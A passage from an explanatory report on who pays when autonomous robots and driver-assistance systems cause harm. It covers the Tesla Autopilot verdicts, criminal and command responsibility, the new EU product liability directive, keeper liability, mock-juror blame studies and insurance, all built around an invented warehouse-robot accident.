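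Mukherjee and Chang apply the method to an accident in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi's software classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Nobody was in the driving seat, so Mukherjee and Chang look at the company's design choices. Other developers had published plans for their cars to stop and stay still after a crash, which suggests a safer design was feasible.

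They would also treat a developer as knowing about a danger that its system had predicted. If the planner at dock 4 had logged "possible pedestrian route" before choosing the walkway, Cho's company would struggle to call the accident unforeseeable. This is a sensible use of the logs, but unless the law requires manufacturers to record such predictions, it gives them a reason to stop.

The method has other limits, some of which Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge. The driver must still prove causation and damage separately, and some unexpected behaviour may not be traceable to any particular design choice. The weights are also a matter of judgement, so two experts could draw the same graph and disagree about who should pay. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) favours schemes that don't require proof of fault when nobody can separate the human contribution from the machine's.

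### What courts have decided so far

The most useful recent decision concerns a driver who was supposed to be supervising his car. In April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in the Florida Keys when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

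Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. The judgment required Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette University Law School, 2025).

In February 2026 a judge refused to set the verdict aside, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla has appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

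The jury's decision supports holding both a careless supervisor and a company responsible for the same accident. Applying the percentages to dock 4 would be risky, though. McGee was responsible for one car and could have looked at the road at any time, whereas Reyes had 12 robots and a 60-second alert. McGee also hadn't left the car to choose how to do an open-ended job.

In another case, fault may depend largely on who was in control at the last moment. In June 2026 the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and a driver whose Model 3 had crashed into her home in Katy, Texas. The driver said that Autopilot was on (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). That finding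 should help Tesla, but it doesn't decide the lawsuit.

Settlements are one reason there are so few rulings. In September 2026, shortly before a jury could hear the case, Tesla settled a claim over a 2023 crash into a fire engine. It had settled another over a pedestrian's death in June (IT之家 reports both). With so few rulings to cite, lawyers for an injured warehouse visitor will have to argue from cases about drivers, forklifts and factory machines.

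### When carelessness becomes a crime

Prosecutors have to prove more than someone suing for compensation, because a criminal court can send a careless person to prison. They must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for most serious crimes that includes a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and unreasonably takes it anyway. For some crimes, gross carelessness is enough.

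A rushed order or a missed alert would rarely meet that standard. In England, manslaughter by gross negligence requires a death, a serious and obvious risk of death, and carelessness bad enough to deserve criminal punishment. The driver at dock 4 survived, so nobody could be guilty of manslaughter. The facts would look much worse if Marsh had read three reports of injuries in walkways, deleted them and told Reyes to ignore the alerts.

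Even gross negligence isn't always a crime. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury in the Florida case had to consider whether Tesla had shown "conscious disregard or indifference to the life, safety, or rights" of others. This was a civil test for punitive damages, and nobody went to prison as a result.

Companies can also commit crimes. Some American courts add together what different employees knew and treat the company as knowing all of it. If Cho's counterpart at the warehouse knew that the robots used walkways, and Marsh knew that the supervisors couldn't keep up, the company might have guilty knowledge that neither person had alone. Prosecution for a workplace safety offence is more likely. British law, for example, requires employers to protect visitors as far as is reasonably practicable, and prosecutors don't have to prove a guilty mind.

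A person who deliberately uses a robot to hurt someone is much easier to convict. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, someone who gets a blameless intermediary to commit a crime is guilty as if they had done it themselves. Mukherjee and Chang regard AI as an ideal example of such an intermediary. The doctrine wouldn't apply to Nair, who wanted the dock empty but didn't intend for a driver to be injured.

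Prosecutions over automated vehicles have so far focused on the person in the driver's seat. In California in 2023, a Tesla driver who had been using Autopilot pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter. A month later, the safety driver in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment. Neither case went to a full trial, so no jury decided how closely a person must watch a machine that usually works.

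In some robot accidents, nobody faces charges. Walker-Munro and Assaad describe two examples. In 1981, a hydraulic robot arm crushed Kenji Urada to death while he was repairing it, and in 2022, a chess robot broke a seven-year-old's finger. In both cases, people blamed the victim for breaking the safety rules.

### Command responsibility

Military commanders can be guilty of crimes that they neither committed nor ordered. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, prosecutors have to prove roughly the following:

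- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime covered by the treaty, such as a war crime.
- The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it for investigation and prosecution.
- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

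For civilian superiors the knowledge test is stricter, because they must have known about the crimes or consciously ignored information that clearly indicated them.

These rules cover people who let others choose the method and then fail to control them, which resembles the use of autonomous weapons, but they fit such weapons badly because a machine can't commit a war crime. In Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, the aircraft has no guilty mind in law, so there is no crime by a subordinate for the commander to answer for or report to prosecutors.

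The knowledge test is also hard to apply. Soldiers' threats or past behaviour may warn a commander that they are planning a massacre, but an aircraft may give no sign before it misreads a white flag, and the attack may be over before anyone can intervene. Even human troops are hard to control from a distance. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in a neighbouring country, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what a remote commander could do.

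Command responsibility still applies if a human subordinate uses the weapon criminally. If an officer deliberately sends the aircraft to attack civilians, a superior who knew and did nothing can be guilty. But if the officer made an honest mistake, there may be no underlying crime, in which case the superior can't be guilty on this basis.

A treaty could close part of this gap by making it a crime to keep using a weapon after learning that it attacks protected people. The commander's own decision would then be the offence, so prosecutors wouldn't have to treat the machine as a soldier. They can already charge a commander who uses a weapon intending to kill civilians. It is harder to charge one who has read two reports of attacks on surrendering soldiers, hopes that a software update has solved the problem, and activates the weapon again.

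## Liability without fault and the division of loss

If nobody was careless, as in the glare and dust example, the driver at dock 4 has to rely on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. It could apply to robots in two main ways. Under product liability, the manufacturer pays if a defective product causes harm. Under keeper or operator liability, whoever runs a dangerous machine pays for the harm it does, even if it isn't defective.

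### The EU's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law for products that a company first supplies or puts into service in the EU from 9 December 2026. The old law still covers earlier products, so two robots in the same warehouse may be subject to different rules. A substantial modification or update may bring an older robot under the new law, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

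The biggest change for robots is that software now counts as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied separately. If Daniel Cho's company bought its planning model from another firm, and the model made the robot defective, the driver could sue both companies. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody developed or supplied it commercially.

Only individuals can claim for their own losses under the directive, so the warehouse company can't use it to recover the cost of a late lorry. The driver could claim for an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for resulting losses such as missed wages. Damage to property also counts, unless the owner used the property only for work.

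If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the driver can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the company that stored and dispatched the robot can be liable. If the driver can't identify any of these companies, a distributor has a month to name one of them or its own supplier, and becomes liable if it doesn't. Some online marketplaces have the same duty.

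The warehouse company isn't on this list if it only uses the robot. It would count as a manufacturer if it had built the robot for its own use, or had substantially modified it outside the manufacturer's control and then put it into service. The Product Liability Directive uses the definition of substantial modification in product safety law where there is one. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrow, so installing a new planning model might not qualify.

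### Defects, learning and updates

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and the other products likely to be used with it. A product isn't defective merely because a better one comes out later.

The court must also consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. Suppose the robot learns over hundreds of nights that the walkway is empty before 06:00, and starts leaving pallets there. Matthias would see a responsibility gap, because the manufacturer couldn't predict what the robot would learn. Under the directive's introductory recitals, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. That seems right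 for compensation, since the manufacturer chose to sell a robot that learns and the driver had no say in that choice.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send updates has that control. If Cho's company could have updated the planner to stop its robots from blocking walkways but didn't, it can't defend itself by proving that they were safe when sold.

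Another defence, for development risks, applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anybody to discover the defect. It would be hard to use at dock 4, because researchers already test planners for unsafe plans, and filling the racks in a simulation would probably have revealed the unsafe plan here.

### How the driver could prove a defect

The driver still has to prove that the robot was defective, that the driver suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This could be difficult because the manufacturer has most of the evidence, so once the driver has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and present it in a form people can understand. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

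The European Parliament and Council also created several presumptions, which the defendant can try to disprove:

| What the court presumes | When | Possible use at dock 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | Cho's company withholds the record of the 05:40 plan |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The manual leaves out required information about suitable working areas |
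| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the harm in foreseeable use | Doubtful, because the robot carried out its plan and reported success |
| Causation | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | A fall is a typical result of badly placed pallets |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the driver shows that the point is likely | Nobody can explain the planner's choice, but it usually chooses the walkway in repeated tests |

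The last presumption is the most useful for robots that plan with a language model, because the driver can succeed without explaining how the model reached its choice.

The right to disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the logs are on the warehouse's own server and the driver sues only the manufacturer, this part of the directive doesn't give the driver access to them. The driver should probably sue both companies, with a negligence claim against the warehouse.

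### Which countries have adopted it

The directive doesn't apply directly, so all 27 member states had to put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Many were unlikely to be ready in time. The table combines a September survey, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), with later information from Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Germany's entry is also more recent than the survey. Its parliament passed the law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules apply from 9 December.

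| Latest known stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Bill in parliament | Czech Republic (November), Netherlands (September) |
| Draft law prepared, late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Poland, Romania, Slovenia |
| Draft law prepared, September | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Sweden |
| First steps, September | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |
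| No known progress, September | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

In a country that misses the deadline, the driver may have to rely on the old national rules for a while, even if the robot is new.

Countries generally can't make the rules stricter or more lenient, but their laws differ in some ways. Finland's draft has no development-risk defence, so a manufacturer there would pay even for a defect that nobody could have discovered. Denmark plans to make distributors liable unless they can show they weren't at fault, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy. Compensation for pain and suffering also depends on national law.

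### American tests for designs and warnings

American courts distinguish manufacturing defects, in which one item departs from its intended design, from unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. A robot with a crooked camera has a manufacturing defect, but the planner at dock 4 probably doesn't, because every customer has the same software and it ran as its developers wrote it. The driver would need to challenge the design or the warnings.

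States use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. Some states combine the two.

The EU test is closer to the consumer-expectations test. Under it, the driver wouldn't have to propose a better design, though doing so could help. The risk-utility test has more in common with negligence, because both weigh a precaution against the harm it could prevent. Making the robots wait for approval before using the floor would be a strong alternative design, because in the earlier invented figures it cost much less than the loss it could prevent.

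A warning is inadequate if reasonable instructions would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If the manual had said "When the racks are full, the robot may leave pallets on any free floor, including walkways", Priya Nair would have known what to rule out in the order. The warning would not have helped the driver, who had no reason to read the manual, so a manufacturer shouldn't substitute a warning for a cheap design change.

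*Benavides v. Tesla*, the 2025 Florida case about a driver who reached for his phone while using Autopilot, included claims about both design and warnings. The families argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and overstated what Autopilot could do. One alternative design would have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. The warehouse equivalent is a robot whose software enforces the operating limits listed in its manual.

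### Is a harmful subtask a defect?

A manufacturer could argue that one bad plan doesn't make a robot defective, just as a known side effect in one patient doesn't make a medicine defective. Any planner that chooses among many options will sometimes choose badly, and a robot that makes fewer mistakes than a forklift driver may still make the warehouse safer overall.

The driver could reply that people in a marked walkway are entitled to expect that a machine won't leave loads there. The driver had no warning about the robot and didn't choose to use it, whereas a patient has usually heard about a medicine's side effects and gets some benefit from taking it.

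In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a device can be defective if it belongs to a group with a potential defect, even if nobody has shown that this particular device has it. A court could similarly judge the planner by how it tends to behave with full racks and a tight deadline, rather than by a single output.

Whether the subtask shows a defect therefore depends largely on where it came from:

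| Source of the subtask | How strong is the case for a defect? |
|---|---|
| Nobody gave the robot a rule about walkways | Fairly strong, because any manufacturer of warehouse robots can foresee the need for one. It is weaker if the manual clearly told customers to write the rule and they ignored it. |
| The robot misread fresh floor markings | Strong, if it was working in normal conditions |
| The warehouse hadn't updated the map | Weak, unless the robot should have detected the walkway with its own cameras |
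| The planner had the rule and the right facts but ignored them | Very strong, because software outside the planner could have blocked the destination |

Replanning after the start does not excuse the manufacturer, which sold a robot that replans. The best evidence would again be repeated runs of the planner. If the planner chose the walkway in 60 runs out of 100, the manufacturer would struggle to argue that the choice was rare. If it did so once in 10,000 runs, a court might reasonably find that the robot was safe enough, and the driver would need another way to get compensation.

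### Making the keeper pay

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper must pay compensation for death, injury or property damage caused by its operation, even if the keeper was not at fault. The keeper is whoever uses the vehicle on their own account and controls its use. This is often the owner but can be a company that leases it. Neither careful maintenance nor a hidden fault in the brakes is a defence. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside such as a landslide.

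The rule also covers self-driving vehicles, for which the usual limits on compensation are twice as high. For deaths and injuries in one accident, the keeper is strictly liable for up to €10 million instead of €5 million. The keeper must have insurance, and for a driverless vehicle the policy must also cover the person who provides technical supervision. An injured person can claim directly from the insurer. If the victim was partly at fault, compensation can fall.

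The driver of an ordinary car is also liable, unless they prove they weren't at fault. A victim who can't tell whether a crash was due to the driver, the software or a worn tyre can claim from the keeper's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the crash.

This law wouldn't help at dock 4, because it generally exempts vehicles that can't go faster than 20 kilometres per hour. Self-driving road vehicles in autonomous operation don't get this exemption, but a warehouse robot isn't one. In July 2026 Germany's parliament passed a further law, the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), but it concerns road traffic accidents involving small electric vehicles such as e-scooters.

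Speed is a poor guide to the danger of a robot that handles heavy loads. If Germany extended the keeper rule to such robots, the warehouse company would pay the driver even in the example with glare and dust. Lawmakers would have to make clear that a robot's "operation" includes what it leaves behind, because pallet 7 was standing still when the driver tripped. They would also have to specify who the keeper is when the manufacturer rents out the robot, runs its software and supervises it remotely, because both companies then control its use and profit from it.

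### The EU plans that failed

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission for a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for harm. Operators could not avoid liability by proving that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Only force majeure would excuse them.

The proposal had two kinds of operator. A front-end operator, such as the warehouse company, has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from using it. A back-end operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. Cho's company would fit this description if it kept managing the planner. If several operators were liable for the same harm, the victim could claim the whole amount from any one of them.

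Operators of high-risk systems would have needed insurance. Compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. For other AI systems, the operator would have been liable unless it proved it wasn't at fault.

The Commission didn't adopt this plan. The AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022 kept the fault requirement but would have made fault-based claims easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

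Wolf Theiss concludes that the new product liability law is now the EU's main no-fault framework for harm caused by AI. The EU therefore has common strict liability rules for a robot's manufacturer but not for its operator. A driver with a claim against the warehouse must rely on national law.

### Should deployers or makers pay?

The manufacturer can change the planner for every customer at once. It also hears about accidents at many sites, while each warehouse may have only one. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a further argument from the American judge Roger Traynor, who wrote in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers.

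The deployer controls the conditions on its site and decides how much to use the robot. If running it on crowded nights costs more in accidents than it earns, a strictly liable deployer has a reason to leave it switched off, whereas one liable only for carelessness may not. The warehouse company is also easier for the driver to find than the developer of a planning model on another continent.

The comparison with employees also supports holding deployers liable. Nguyen and colleagues add that doing so would stop companies from using an AI system's "autonomy" to avoid liability.

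The main objection to making deployers pay is that a small company may be liable for a mistake in software it can't inspect or change. If only manufacturers paid, deployers would have less reason to keep their maps up to date. The German system deals with both problems fairly well by letting the victim collect from the keeper first and leaving the businesses to argue about the cause. This seems the best arrangement for robots that plan their own work, provided the deployer is insured and can recover money from the manufacturer of a defective product.

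### Dividing the $100,000

Suppose that a court finds the driver 10 per cent at fault for looking at a phone, the warehouse company 50 per cent and Cho's company 40 per cent. Under comparative negligence, the driver's compensation falls in proportion to the driver's own share:

compensation = loss × (1 − driver's share) = $100,000 × 0.9 = $90,000

How much the driver can collect from each company depends on how the law divides liability between them. With several liability, each pays only its own share. With joint and several liability, the driver can collect the full $90,000 from either company, which can then ask the other for a contribution. A few American states, including Maryland and Virginia, still use the much harsher rule of contributory negligence, which bars a driver who was even 1 per cent at fault from recovering anything in a negligence claim.

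| Rule | Warehouse finally pays | Maker finally pays | Driver receives | Driver receives if the maker is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $50,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $50,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first two rules give the same result as long as everyone can pay. If the maker is bankrupt, several liability leaves the driver $40,000 short, while joint and several liability makes the warehouse cover the gap. Joint and several liability can be hard on a company with a small share of the fault. If the warehouse were only 1 per cent at fault and the maker 89 per cent, the warehouse could still have to pay the whole $90,000.

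Some states compromise by using a threshold. If joint and several liability applies only to a defendant at least 51 per cent at fault, the warehouse, at 50 per cent, owes only its own $50,000. Moving one percentage point of fault from the maker to the warehouse would make the warehouse liable for $90,000. If the maker is bankrupt, the driver would then recover $40,000 more.

Under the new EU rules, if the robot was defective, its maker owes the driver the same compensation whether or not the warehouse was also to blame. The driver could therefore collect $90,000 from the maker, which might then recover part of it from the warehouse under national law. A court may reduce or refuse the compensation if the driver was also at fault.

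*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how much several liability can matter. The jury put the compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's 33 per cent share came to about $42.6 million, and Florida law didn't make the company cover the driver's share of about $86 million, an amount few drivers could come close to paying.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

A jury can't assign fault to an AI system in a normal verdict, because the system isn't a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame people would otherwise have given the system. They recruited 199 Americans online, and each judged two of four invented cases. The cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. All concerned generative AI, such as chatbots, rather than robots.

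Participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36 per cent) blamed the AI at least once. They blamed it more often in the two cases where the company had also contributed to the harm.

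One participant's answers show where that blame could go:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | Excluded |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | Excluded |
| If all three shares grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | Excluded |

Under comparative negligence, this victim would receive $75,000 for a $100,000 loss. If the company also paid the AI's share, the victim would receive $90,000.

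In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), people moved at least part of its share to the victim, the user or both. This figure includes answers that simply scaled up the other three shares in proportion. In 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent), the victim or user received more blame, and the company less, than proportional scaling would have given them. The lower figure is better evidence that people shifted blame away from the company, but it may still be too high. Everyone learned that the AI was excluded, so there was no comparison group to show how much people change their answers when they simply repeat the task.

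In a third round, some participants learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, such as contributory negligence, and saw how their percentages would affect the payments. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the threshold, as did 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant raised the company's share from 10 to 51 per cent, enough to make it jointly liable, and justified the change with an assumption that wasn't in the case.

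Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI, so that a victim doesn't lose money when blame shifts to a user who can't pay. This wouldn't help if the blame shifted to the victim, the only shift in 23 of the 97 answers. The participants answered alone, without lawyers or jury deliberation. Still, the driver's lawyer at dock 4 has a good reason to explain early that people chose the planner and its limits, because jurors may otherwise start by blaming the robot and later shift some of that blame to the driver.

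### Insurance and contracts

The company that a court orders to pay may not bear the final cost. Cho's company and the warehouse can agree in the purchase contract that one will indemnify the other, or repay it for certain losses. For example, Cho's company could cover accidents caused by planning errors, while the warehouse covers those caused by an outdated map. If the warehouse instead agreed to repay all losses, it would end up paying the full $90,000 despite being only half at fault.

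These agreements don't bind the driver, who never signed them. The European Parliament and Council also bar manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person. But they let a robot's maker agree not to reclaim damages from a small company that supplies its software. This protects the small company and gives the maker a good reason to test the company's software carefully.

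An indemnity is useful only if the company that gives it can pay, so the contract should also require insurance. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for German insurance brokers, warns that the new law could leave businesses with gaps in their existing cover. Reed Smith advise companies to check whether their policies cover software, data loss and psychological injury, and to state in their contracts who must provide safety updates.

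Insurance can also pay the victim before anyone has established the cause. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a self-driving car to pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible. The driver at dock 4 may already have similar cover, because many countries require employers to provide workers' compensation or accident insurance that pays without proof of fault. This cover often pays less than the full loss, and the insurer may be able to reclaim its payments from the warehouse or the manufacturer.

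Insurance may make a company less careful if the premium stays the same whatever precautions the company takes. In the earlier invented example, letting 12 robots use the floor without approval caused an expected loss of about $175,000 a year, while making them wait for approval cost about $36,500. An insurer that cut the premium by $50,000 for warehouses that require approval would give Helen Marsh a financial reason to require it before anyone got hurt.
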